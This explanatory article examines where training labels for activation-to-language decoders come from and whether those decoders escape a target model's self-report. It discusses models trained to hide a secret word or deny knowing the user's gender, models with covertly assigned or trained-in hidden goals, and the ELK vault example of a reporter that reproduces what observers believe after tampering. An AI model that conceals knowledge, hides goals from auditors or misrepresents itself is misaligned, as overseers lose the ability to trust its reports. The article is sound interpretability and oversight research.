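# Where the training labels for activation-to-language decoders come from, and whether they escape self-report

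## What an activation decoder is and what its training labels must supply

An activation-to-language decoder is a language model trained to describe, in ordinary sentences, what the internal states of another language model contain. It takes numbers copied from inside that other model (the target model) and a question, such as "What is the assistant's goal?", and writes an answer. Papers also call it an activation oracle, a verbalizer or an explainer. Its main intended use is auditing, because a language model can hold information that it leaves out of its replies. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested decoders on models that other researchers had trained to fit their replies to the user's gender and to deny knowing it when asked.

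Each example used to train a decoder needs a true statement about some of the target model's activations. Nobody can read that statement directly from the activations, so researchers have to get it from another source. If it comes, even indirectly, from the target model's self-reports, the decoder may do no more than repeat them.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network processes each vector separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

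An activation is the vector a language model computes at one layer for one token. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), each activation has 4,096 numbers. Qwen3-8B, an open model that much of this research uses, has 36 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,600 activations.

Only the last layer has a built-in translation into words. An older method, the logit lens, applies that translation to the middle layers and gives a list of likely next tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that this method is weak because middle-layer vectors may have a quite different format from the one the output step takes. A list of next tokens is also a poor way to express a goal or a belief about the user, which decoders should do better.

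### One training step

Most decoders start as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues add a small set of extra weights, a LoRA adapter, to the copy and train only those. Switching the adapter off turns the decoder back into the target model.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) illustrate the procedure with an example in *LatentQA*. They instruct the target model to act as a pirate and then ask it what colour the sky is. While the target processes this prompt, they record its activations at layer 15, near the middle of the network, where they expect the richest information about meaning. They put these activations into the decoder's prompt, followed by the question "How will the assistant speak?" The label, meaning the text the decoder should produce, is "Like a pirate". Training then adjusts the decoder's weights to make this label more probable, while leaving the target model unchanged.

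The activations enter the decoder at placeholder tokens. In the version of Karvonen and colleagues the decoder's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a row of question marks, one per activation, then the question. The question marks have vectors of their own, like any other tokens. After the decoder's second layer, the code adds one activation to each of them:

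$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}$$

Here $i$ numbers the placeholders, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the decoder's own vector at placeholder $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the activation from the target model, and $\mathbf{h}_i'$ is the vector the decoder continues with. The double bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing $\mathbf{v}_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert$ gives it the same length as $\mathbf{h}_i$ (hence "norm-matched"). For example, if $\mathbf{h}_i = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\mathbf{v}_i = (0, 10)$, the formula adds $(0, 5)$ to $\mathbf{h}_i$ and gives $(3, 9)$. An activation of $(0, 1000)$ would give the same result, so the decoder gets no information about how large the target's activation was.

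Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting after the second layer, the vectors at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training, so the team switched to adding. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the same formula but multiplies the added term by an adjustable strength, set to 1 by default. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger injection barely changed their overall benchmark score but raised their score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

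What remains is the quantity that training minimises, the cross-entropy of the label:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi\left(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\; q,\; \mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_K\right)$$

The label's tokens are $y_1$ to $y_T$, the question is $q$, the activations are $\mathbf{v}_1$ to $\mathbf{v}_K$, and the decoder's trainable weights are $\phi$. The decoder gives each label token a probability $p_\phi$, given the question, the activations and the preceding label tokens. Suppose "Like a pirate" is three tokens and the decoder gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3. Karvonen and colleagues trained on roughly a million examples, each with activations, a question and an answer.

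Nothing in the formula refers to what the activations contain. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) write the label as $T(\mathcal{M}, q)$, the output of an outside procedure $T$ applied to the target model $\mathcal{M}$ and the question $q$. The decoder learns to predict that output. If $T$ is systematically wrong, a decoder with low loss has learned the error.

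### Why training replaced untrained decoders

The first decoders used no labels. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) asked an ordinary chat model to summarise a message but put an activation in the message's place, so the model summarised the activation. The model tended to add content that the activation did not hold. Given an activation that held only "Mount Everest", it might add that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, and a reader could not tell which words came from the activation and which from the model's writing habits. *SelfIE* therefore scored each word by how much its probability rose when the activation was in place.

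In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that repeats words in pairs and ends in a question mark. They replaced the question mark's vector with an activation, so that the model would continue the pattern with the word the activation stood for. They used other prompts to track how the model processes a name across its layers. Activations from the last token of "Alexander the Great" were decoded first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and only in later layers as Alexander. They also warned that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct reading does not prove that the activation held all the information in that reading.

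Both methods were fragile. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between middle-layer activations and the ordinary token vectors that a language model has learned to process. Training teaches the decoder to interpret those activations. When asked to name the person the target model had been instructed to impersonate, their trained decoder beat SelfIE by 76 percentage points on an easy list of names and 77.3 on a hard one. Li and colleagues compared a trained decoder with SelfIE on internal model directions that already had written descriptions. A judge model scored the trained decoder's descriptions at 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the existing ones, against 40.1 for SelfIE, even though SelfIE had the best of five tries at different insertion strengths.

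Part of that second gap is probably there because the decoder learned how such descriptions are usually written. On another measure, which checks how well a description predicts where the direction is active, the trained decoder still scored higher, but by much less (45.1 versus 36.4).

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders with factual questions about a subject in the target's prompt, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, a trained decoder got 64% right and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when given only the text of the prompt, without any activations. A decoder could therefore beat Patchscopes on this test by rebuilding the prompt from the activation and answering from its own general knowledge, which is known as text inversion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026)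 attributes the problem to using one model for both reading and answering, and proposes using separate models.

Whatever the size of the gain from training, it also lets a decoder inherit faults from its labels. The decoder's answers come to depend on its training examples, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained decoders on the activations of models that hide a secret word, expecting the decoders to become specialists. For one group of models, a decoder trained on the original, unmodified model named the secret word 94% of the time, while decoders trained on a model hiding that very word named it only 35% of the time. Simple classifiers could still find the word inside these decoders, so they had received the information but learned not to output it.

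### What a label consists of

Training a program to caption photographs also requires pairs, and Pan and colleagues took their method partly from that field. An annotator who doubts the caption "a brown dog on a beach" can check it against the photograph, but no one can check a label by looking at an activation's 4,096 numbers. Every label for an activation is therefore inferred from something else that a person can inspect. It helps to consider separately what determines whether a label is true, who words it, and which activations it is paired with.

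In the pirate example, the label is that the assistant will speak like a pirate, and the researcher's instruction makes this true only as far as the target obeys. Pan and colleagues found that with a plain "Imagine you are..." the target did not always stay in character, and they had to strengthen the wording. For other labels, such as whether a film review is positive, a human annotation determines the correct answer, regardless of how the target behaves.

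Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the wording, and whoever does that can add content. When asked about the pirate's goal, it answered "To sail the Seven Seas", although the instruction didn't mention sailing. That answer comes from the stock image of a pirate, which may or may not have been present in the target model's activations.

The effect of a label also depends on which activations it is attached to. If "Like a pirate" is attached to activations on the words of the pirate instruction, the decoder has to do little more than read the instruction back. If it is attached to activations on the later question about the sky, the decoder has to find a trace of the instruction there. If the activations hold no such trace, the label is still true, but it trains the decoder to guess. Bauer and colleagues suspect that this happened with many of the labels in the LatentQA dataset,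 where the answers depend on details of a long prompt that the activations may not have kept. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle research describes a related case, in which the target model's activations encode several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. A decoder trained on labels about users' backgrounds could draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the target.

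### Self-report and circularity

Self-report is a target model's statements about its own states, goals or reasons. Self-presentation is broader and covers the character and motives that show in its outputs, stated or not.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary conversation, and both generally behaved well on questions unrelated to medicine. Suppose an auditor asks such a model about itself and it replies that it is a harmless assistant. That reply is self-report. Its polite, sensible answers about cooking or grammar are self-presentation, and they also suggest that it is harmless. Now suppose someone trains a decoder on this model's activations, using labels from a second language model that read those conversations and reasonably wrote, "The assistant wants to help the user safely". The auditor asks the decoder whether the model is harmless,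 the decoder outputs "yes", and the auditor records that an internal examination has confirmed the model's claim.

Checking a model's self-report with a decoder whose training labels depend on that same self-report is circular. The decoder's agreement confirms nothing, because the claim was already in its labels. Circularity biases the decoder towards the target model's account of itself, in the cases for which an auditor wants the decoder. An ordinary label error, such as marking a hostile film review as friendly, makes the decoder a little worse at film reviews but doesn't favour the model's account.

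Researchers have drawn labels from five kinds of source, and have also tried a training signal that needs no labels:

- **System prompts, personas and user profiles.** Somebody assigns the target a role or a user, and the label describes the assignment.
- **The input text.** The label gives a property of the text, such as its sentiment, or the words just before or after the activation.
- **The target's own outputs.** The label comes from what the target went on to write.
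- **Measurements inside the model.** A researcher alters an activation, for instance, and the label records what happened to the output.
- **Facts and goals trained into a model.** The label states what the researcher put there.
- **Reconstruction, in place of labels.** One model describes an activation, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match.

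## How labels can carry a model's self-report into its decoder

A decoder can learn to repeat the target model's self-description without anyone intending it. Sometimes the wording of the labels contains that self-description, and a better label source removes it. But even when every label is true, the decoder can still end up describing the target as the target describes itself, because no training example penalised it for doing so.

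### When a model writes the labels

Self-report enters the labels most directly when the target model produces them. A researcher who needs a label for "What is the assistant trying to do?" could prompt the target with that question and train the decoder to produce the same answer from the activations. This is circular because the decoder learns to predict the target's self-report.

Such labels would probably be poor. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested twelve model configurations on nine kinds of behaviour. They measured, for instance, how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, and then asked the model to estimate that rate. When the models had only a description of the situation, their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect linear relation. Llama-3.3-70B estimated 0% for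 every academic subject. The errors also tended in one direction. For harmful behaviours, the models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general".

Those figures come from forecasts of behaviour, so they don't transfer directly to decoder labels, which describe activations. The main concern is that the forecasts are biased in one direction, because collecting more labels with the same bias doesn't average it out.

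Some of what a target writes is not self-report. The decoder in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) was trained to predict a response in 20% of its data and the next step of written reasoning in another 5%. Such a label correctly records some text, even if the text is false. These labels become a problem when the text is about the model ("I have no hidden goals"), or when an auditor mistakes a predicted reasoning step for the real cause of an answer.

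Having another model write the labels changes little if that model sees only the target's statements. A more capable annotator will summarise the statements more faithfully, but that doesn't help when they are wrong. It does help to provide different evidence. When Blandfort and Pawar gave each target its own measured record from other situations, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, reached 0.28 with the same records. The useful information was in the record, and the target had no visible advantage in interpreting it.

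An annotator may also share the target's assumptions. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves reached only 0.24, while the average of the other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. Much of a model's self-description therefore seems to be a general picture of how AI assistants behave. An annotator with that picture could write nearly the same labels without reading the target's self-description.

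Researchers can keep self-report out of the labels by taking them from a source other than testimony, such as a measurement or a fact the researchers set themselves. But such sources can't answer many of the questions an auditor wants to ask.

### When a description of behaviour passes for a description of an inner state

A true label can mislead if people read it as an answer to a different question. Bersia and Gaintseva trained some of their word-hiding models to give clues without naming the word, and others to refuse when a user asked for it. An annotator who reads a refusal would be right to write "The assistant declines to reveal the word" but wrong to write "The assistant does not know the word", and the transcript may look the same whether or not the model knows it. The activations do differ. Simple classifiers could tell which word a model was hiding almost perfectly, even from refusals,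 though they may partly have recognised the individual model rather than the word.

Careful wording fixes the label, but the audit can still go wrong. An auditor will want to ask what the assistant knows or wants, and a decoder trained only on behavioural labels has to generalize from them to answer. The easiest way to do that is to name whatever knowledge or goal the behaviour suggests, such as a kind motive for a polite model. To prevent this, a researcher needs some labels about inner states that don't come from behaviour, such as labels for knowledge the researcher trained into the model.

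### When no training example separates truth from self-presentation

A conflict case is an example in which the target's self-presentation differs from a fact about it that researchers know by other means. One example is a model that has information about the user's gender but denies having it.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs, each with an activation and a yes/no label for "Does the assistant know the answer?" In 980 of them, the target presents itself accurately. In the other 20, it knows the answer but acts as if it didn't. One decoder outputs the truth every time, and another outputs whatever the target's self-presentation suggests. The table shows how many of each decoder's outputs differ from its training labels.

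| Training labels | Errors of the truth-reading decoder | Errors of the presentation-reading decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter's true labels | 0 | 20 |
| The target's own testimony | 20 | 0 |
| True labels, conflict cases left out | 0 | 0 |
| The experimenter's labels with 5% random errors | 50 (expected) | 68 (expected) |
| True labels, except that 11 of the 20 conflict cases follow the target | 11 | 9 |

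When the training data includes conflict cases, where the model's testimony differs from the truth, true labels favour the truth-reading decoder. Using testimony as labels favours the decoder that reproduces testimony, because every accurate reading of a conflict case counts as a mistake. Without conflict cases, both decoders fit the labels perfectly, so the result depends on which is easier to learn from the starting weights.

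Random errors do surprisingly little harm. If 5% of the experimenter's labels are wrong, the truth-reading decoder disagrees with 50 of the 1,000. The presentation-reading decoder disagrees with 49 of the 980 ordinary labels (5%) and with 19 of the 20 conflict labels (the 95% that are still correct), which makes 68. More generally, if $c$ is the share of conflict cases and $e$ the random error rate, the expected error rates are

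$$E_{\text{truth}} = e, \qquad E_{\text{presentation}} = e(1-c) + (1-e)c = e + c(1-2e)$$

The gap between them is $c(1-2e)$. It shrinks as the noise grows, but the truth-reading decoder keeps its expected lead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The two decoders make identical errors on the 980 ordinary pairs, so the truth-reading one can lose its lead by chance only if at least ten of the 20 conflict labels are wrong. At a 5% error rate, the probability of that is about 1 in 90 million.

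In the table's last row, an annotator labels all the ordinary cases correctly but accepts the target's self-report in 11 of the 20 conflict cases. These labels are 98.9% accurate, compared with about 95% for the noisy set, yet they favour the presentation-reading decoder, which makes 9 errors against them while the other decoder makes 11. The target's self-report is 98% accurate here. A label set's accuracy is its share of correct labels, while its independence depends on whether the wrong labels coincide with the target's self-presentation. For a decoder meant to check self-report, independent noise does less harm than a much smaller number of errors correlated with that self-report.

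The example simplifies real training, where a decoder that gets 20 pairs in 1,000 wrong incurs only a small penalty. If self-presentation is much easier to read than the truth, the decoder may keep reading self-presentation or memorise the exceptions. Researchers therefore need many varied conflict cases, which is one reason they train models to deny things they know.

Karvonen and colleagues took all their training activations from the original model and applied the finished decoder to fine-tuned versions of it. The labels therefore contained none of the audited model's self-reports, including any lies, but this doesn't by itself supply conflict cases.

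A decoder can also learn to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva trained decoders on a model that was hiding a word, then asked them to name that word. Decoders trained on a model that hid a *different* word did better, naming the first word 71% of the time, and decoders trained on the original model did better still. So part of the loss came from training on modified models in general, and the rest was specific to the word. A plausible explanation is that the word's trace was present throughout training but was seldom needed to predict the labels, so the decoder learned to ignore it. A decoder could learn in the same way to leave out a goal that affects all of a target's activations.

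### The two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*

The argument behind the row of zeros predates most activation decoders. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture stays the same. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the labels after watching the video.

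Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each position, the translator searches the positions in the room for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If the labels come from simple situations that people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. After successful tampering, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

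When the labellers make mistakes, the simulator has the advantage because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues note that it can copy any systematic error, as in the table's last row. If the labeller's beliefs come from the target's conduct, the simulator becomes a presentation-reading decoder. Activation decoders arguably also have a harder task, because auditors often want to know what an AI is "trying" to do. Christiano and colleagues deliberately avoided such claims and restricted themselves to plain physical facts.

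Their first remedy amounts to adding conflict cases. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels, so the labels contain facts the observers missed. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very careful observer who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. Such a reporter would fit all the labels and still fail when a more capable system used a trick that no human understands. By the same reasoning, conflict cases that researchers build can teach a decoder about the kinds of concealment researchers know how to build, but they leave other kinds untested.

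Christiano and colleagues then looked for ways to prefer the translator when both reporters fit the data:

- They considered penalising complexity, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If the predictor's representation is foreign enough, however, translating it could be more complicated still.
- A penalty on computation looked more hopeful to them, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They could not show that it would always win.
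- Proposals from other people followed. One was to reward reporters for more variable answers, on the idea that the truth varies more than what people can see. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample: a simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and pick among the stories that fit the video.
- Varma and Kumar, with a co-author, won a prize for a design in which the predictor has to rely on the reporter's output to make its forecasts. A human simulator would discard knowledge that the predictor needs, so its forecasts should suffer. The argument assumes that a translator loses nothing of importance when it puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms.

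Many people doubt that the problem will be this bad in practice. Training on easy questions may produce an honest reporter, and Christiano and colleagues call this plausible at first sight. But they reject a method if they can conceive of a single way it could fail, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than their overseers. Christiano put the chance of meeting this strict standard at perhaps 50%.

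A contributor to *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection, that training strengthens particular computations step by step rather than searching all possible reporters for the one with the best score. The existence of a well-scoring simulator therefore doesn't show that training would produce one. That is correct, but the labels alone still don't determine which reporter training produces. For activation decoders the question is partly empirical, and researchers can test a finished decoder on conflict cases it has not seen. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studied the problem experimentally, using simple classifiers to look for patterns in activations that track the truth even when the model's output is false.

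For people who need something usable now, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters on different data, with different penalties, and treating an action as suspect if *any* of them reports tampering. They also suggest penalising only clearly wrong answers, and very carefully relabelling the few examples that have an unusually strong influence on the reporter. The advice seems sound for decoders too, provided the label sources differ enough that they don't share the same mistake.

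### When the decoder starts as a copy of the target

Most decoders start with the target's weights, so they inherit its habits of description. If a developer trained the target to describe AI assistants as helpful and harmless, the decoder will initially tend to do the same. Training on labels can override that tendency on the questions the labels cover. On other questions, and wherever the labels fit two readings equally well, the inherited tendency may determine the decoder's answer.

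Better labels can therefore reduce the self-report that reaches the decoder this way, but they can't eliminate it. Starting the decoder from a different model removes the target's particular tendencies, but a copy of the target may decode the target's activations more easily. Researchers have tested this possibility with labels measured inside the target.

A decoder built from another company's model will also have been trained on a great deal of text about how AI assistants behave, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models share much of this general picture. Christiano and colleagues discuss a parallel case, in which a reporter shares weights with the predictor and so can reuse the predictor's knowledge of how people judge things. In their view, separating the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the reporter can learn to model people by itself.

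### Training self-report on questions with checkable answers

For some questions, such as whether a model has desires or feels pain, nobody has an outside answer to use as a label. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) regarded existing models' self-reports on such questions as worthless. They proposed training a model to answer many questions about itself that people can check, such as how accurate it is on some topic, whether it wrote a given text, and which part of the input most influenced its answer. Researchers would then test the model on whole categories of question left out of training. If it did well, Perez and Long hoped, it would be drawing on its own internal states and might go on doing so for questions that nobody can check.

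Perez and Long raised most of the objections themselves. A model's training text is full of people saying they are in pain, and of confident statements about whether AI can be conscious. Developers may reward certain self-descriptions when they train on human feedback. A system that pursues an objective could claim feelings to influence people. In response, they propose filtering or tagging text that could distort self-reports, leaving such claims out of feedback training, and training for truthfulness in general.

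They also recognized that the training might change the state itself, but they argue that some inferences would still hold. If the training could only have created the state and not removed it, a trained model's report that it *lacks* the state is still evidence that the original model lacked it too.

As with the two reporters, a model that examines its own states and a model that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can do equally well on every checkable question, including the held-back ones. Perez and Long's best defence is their proposal to train a control model on matched questions that require no self-examination, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" in place of "What is *your* average accuracy?" If the model trained on questions about itself is much more likely than the control to claim some state, self-examination has presumably contributed to the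 claim.

Later experiments partly support the proposal. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to random numerical weights that set, for instance, how much each feature of a product should count. The models never saw the weights. Their reports of how much each feature counted correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, and training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

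The review *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the gain extended to preferences nobody had trained into the models, where the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Ordinary models could not guess the random weights, so common sense does not explain the result. But the fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about price", and the models may have retrieved that fact without observing any decision process.

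Blandfort and Pawar got less encouraging results when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports much wider generalisation from a more diverse set of trained-in behaviours, but leaves open whether the models have any access to themselves beyond what their training data would reveal. All of these tests use answers that somebody can check, so none of them covers the questions Perez and Long wanted the method to answer.

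One way around this is to examine where a self-report comes from instead of whether it is true. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the parts of a network that produce a preference with the parts that produce the report of it. The two coincided in models whose reports were faithful. So far the method works for simple preferences in one family of models, and it can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones.

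Perez and Long also wanted to compare self-reports with evidence from inside the model, reasoning that agreement between the two would strengthen both. A decoder could provide such evidence only if its labels did not come from the self-reports.

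## Labels from system prompts, assigned personas and user profiles

A researcher can put a fact into the target's prompt and use that fact as the label, without asking the target anything about itself. The prompt can assign a role, describe the user, or list tasks and prohibitions. These labels are easy to make in large numbers, and Pan and colleagues used them for what they regard as the first attempt to train a decoder that answers open questions about activations.

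### The LatentQA dataset

Most prompts are of little use for this purpose, because they produce nothing worth describing. A target that answers "What color is the sky?" does so in its default style. Pan and colleagues therefore put an instruction, which they call the control, in front of an ordinary user message, which they call the stimulus. They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They wrote a list of seed instructions by hand.
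2. OpenAI's o1-preview brainstormed more of them, and the team removed duplicates. The prompt asked for variety, including some dark goals, and told the model to stay away from its usual nostalgia, calmness and joy.
3. For each instruction, o1-preview wrote a dialogue. It contains the instruction in a user's words, a reply in which the assistant agrees to it, a later user message that must not hint at it, and a completion that carries it out.
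4. From the dialogue, o1-preview wrote pairs of questions and answers. Some ask for a description of the assistant, and others ask what the instruction would imply in a different situation.

The resulting dataset has 16,732 items. Just over half (8,703) are "extractive" items, in which the control supplies some information, such as a fact about the 1996 Olympics. The rest concern how the assistant behaves, with 4,670 goals (such as using alliteration in the next sentence) and 3,359 personas.

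One of the published examples shows how a single instruction turns into training data. The control asks the assistant to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The user then mentions being hesitant about setting ambitious goals. In the completion, the assistant recommends aiming high and boasts that it surpassed its own last goal without effort. This dialogue yields three types of example, which differ in where the activations come from:

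- **Control.** The activations come from the instruction. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the label is that it briefly conveys a sense of self-assured victory.
- **Stimulus.** The activations come only from the user's message about ambitious goals. The question is how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the label is that it will recount them with superiority and ease.
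- **Stimulus and completion.** The activations come from the user's message and the boastful reply. The question is how the model should contribute to a conversation about realistic expectations. According to the label, it should suggest that other people may need those, while for itself extraordinary outcomes are normal.

In the stimulus examples, with or without the completion, the decoder does not receive the instruction's own activations. An activation on the word "hubris" still contains much of that word's vector, so a decoder that received it could copy the word. Pan and colleagues found in early experiments that decoders trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalise, and they count this masking among the three changes that mattered.

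The target processes the whole prompt, so attention can carry the instruction's content, though not necessarily all of it, into the vectors for "ambitious goals". The control specified a brief effect in one reply, but o1-preview's answers extend it to conversations that never take place, about past difficulties and realistic expectations. The activations can hardly contain those answers, so the decoder has to extrapolate from the instruction as o1-preview did. Critics argue that such questions encourage guessing, and researchers have since built a replacement dataset from the target's own outputs.

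### The hidden-persona test

Pan and colleagues tested the decoder by giving the target a system prompt of the form "Pretend you are X" and using the decoder to identify X. The 25 easy personas were a mix of fictional characters, scientists and political figures, such as Winnie the Pooh, Marie Curie and Cleopatra. The 25 hard personas were all scientists, whose replies are more difficult to tell apart. None of these names appeared in the decoder's training data. Every persona received the same five user messages, which were instructions drawn at random from the public dataset Alpaca.

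The decoder received activations from the user's message only. For the easy list, it had to say who the assistant's persona was, and for the hard list, what the assistant's most famous discovery was. GPT-4 matched each answer to one of the 25 names, so random guessing would score 4%. In a competing method, GPT-4 read the whole dialogue, including the reply that the target wrote in character, and named the persona directly.

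The decoder beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one, much less than its lead over the untrained SelfIE. In one case the target was playing Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and hinted that it was a codebreaker. GPT-4 could not tell whether it was Shannon or Alan Turing, since the hint fits both equally well, but the decoder gave details that pointed to Shannon.

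The decoder did much better with larger models. It identified 30% of the easy personas and 12% of the hard ones with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 96% and 88% with the 3-billion version, and 100% and 92% with the 8-billion version. On Google's Gemma 3, the decoder scored 90% and 80%, while GPT-4 scored 76% on both lists. The decoder's lead on the hard list was one persona in 25.

These results show that the target's activations carry a trace of the persona while the target is still processing the user's message, and that a decoder can find it. They do not show that the decoder is better than GPT-4 at inferring personas. The target computed those activations with the name in its prompt, whereas GPT-4 had to infer the name from the style and content of a reply.

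### An instruction given, a role played and a goal held

The experimenters supplied the instruction behind each LatentQA label, so the label's truth does not depend on the target model's testimony. But most labels about goals and personas go beyond the instruction. Pan and colleagues define the task as predicting qualities of the model's *future completions*, meaning how the model presents itself.

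The target did not always follow its instructions, so o1-preview, which followed them better, wrote the dialogues. The labels are therefore true of the dialogues, but the target only processed a reply that another model had written, and its own reply might have been less boastful. Pan and colleagues call the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

The prompt for writing a goal dialogue requires the assistant to agree enthusiastically to the goal, explain its strategy, and then achieve the goal in a later reply. The instruction, what the assistant says it will do, and what it does therefore always match, so a decoder could fit the labels by tracking any of the three.

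The prompt determines which instruction the target received, and the target's outputs show which role it is playing. For an auditor, the target holds a goal if that goal steers its choices, which can happen even when the prompt doesn't mention the goal and the visible role suggests a different one.

| Case | Instruction given | Role played | Goal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat model obeys an instruction to be a pirate | Act as a pirate | Pirate | Probably the same as without the instruction |
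| A chat model refuses a harmful request | Carry out the request | Cautious assistant | Not the requested one |
| A shopping assistant obeys a prompt to favour one brand secretly | Favour the brand and look neutral | Neutral adviser | Favour the brand, at least while the prompt is there |
| A model has acquired a secret goal in training | None | Ordinary assistant | The secret goal |

LatentQA trains a decoder on cases like the pirate. Would such a decoder also work on a goal that nobody assigned?

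A decoder trained on assigned personas could plausibly also read characters that a model acquired in training. Because the instruction is masked, the decoder has to rely on the instruction's effect on the target's activations at later tokens. If the target represents assigned and trained characters in much the same way, the decoder's skill should transfer. Steering experiments give this some support. Pan and colleagues chose the answer they wanted from the decoder, then adjusted the target's weights until its activations made that answer more probable. This gave Llama 3 an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, a persona absent from the training data. The same method weakened the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over neutral versions, reducing the average gap in log-probability from 4.05 to 3.70. The decoder's answers therefore depend, at least partly, on features that affect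 the target's behavior.

However, every persona in the test was named in the prompt, where attention could copy the name to later tokens. A decoder may have learned to look for traces of a recent instruction, whereas a goal learned in training leaves no prompt text to copy. Every LatentQA item also involves an instruction, so the decoder gets no practice at reporting that there is nothing unusual to find. When asked about the goal of an ordinary model, it may well name one anyway.

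The persona results alone favour the sceptical answer. They are good evidence that a decoder could expose a covert instruction, such as the shopping assistant's, but they provide little evidence about goals that come from training. Karvonen and colleagues combined this kind of data with other tasks and tested their decoders on models that had been given secrets through training. Such tests address the question much more directly.

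### What the target assumes about its user

System prompts can also describe the person the target model is talking to. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to read the assumptions that a model makes about its user and that shape its answers. For example, a model that has inferred from a mention of the Eiffel Tower that the user is French may give exchange rates in euros. This can help the user, but a model might also give worse answers to someone who seems unlikely to check them.

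Choi and colleagues label such an assumption with the model's *revealed belief*, meaning the assumption that best explains the model's answers to practical questions. If a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model recommends a dress, the revealed belief is that the user is a woman. The truth about the user cannot serve as the label, because the model's assumption may be wrong.

Their training set, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, such as gender, marital status and how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated system prompts that disclose it directly or indirectly ("The user is a mother of 2 children"). For each attribute, they generated user questions whose answers depend on it. They then kept only the prompt-question pairs in which the target model acted on the information.

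To check this, they sampled two replies from the target. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged which value each reply assumed, choosing from a list that included "none of the above". It did so ten times per reply, with the options in a different order each time. Averaging its probabilities gives

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}(a)$$

where $a$ is a value of the attribute, $N = 2$ is the number of replies, $m = 10$ is the number of orderings, and $p_{ij}(a)$ is the probability the judge gave to $a$ for reply $i$ in ordering $j$. A pair stayed in the dataset if the disclosed value $a^*$ had the highest average and also satisfied

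$$p(a^*) > p_{\text{baseline}}(a^*) + 0.01$$

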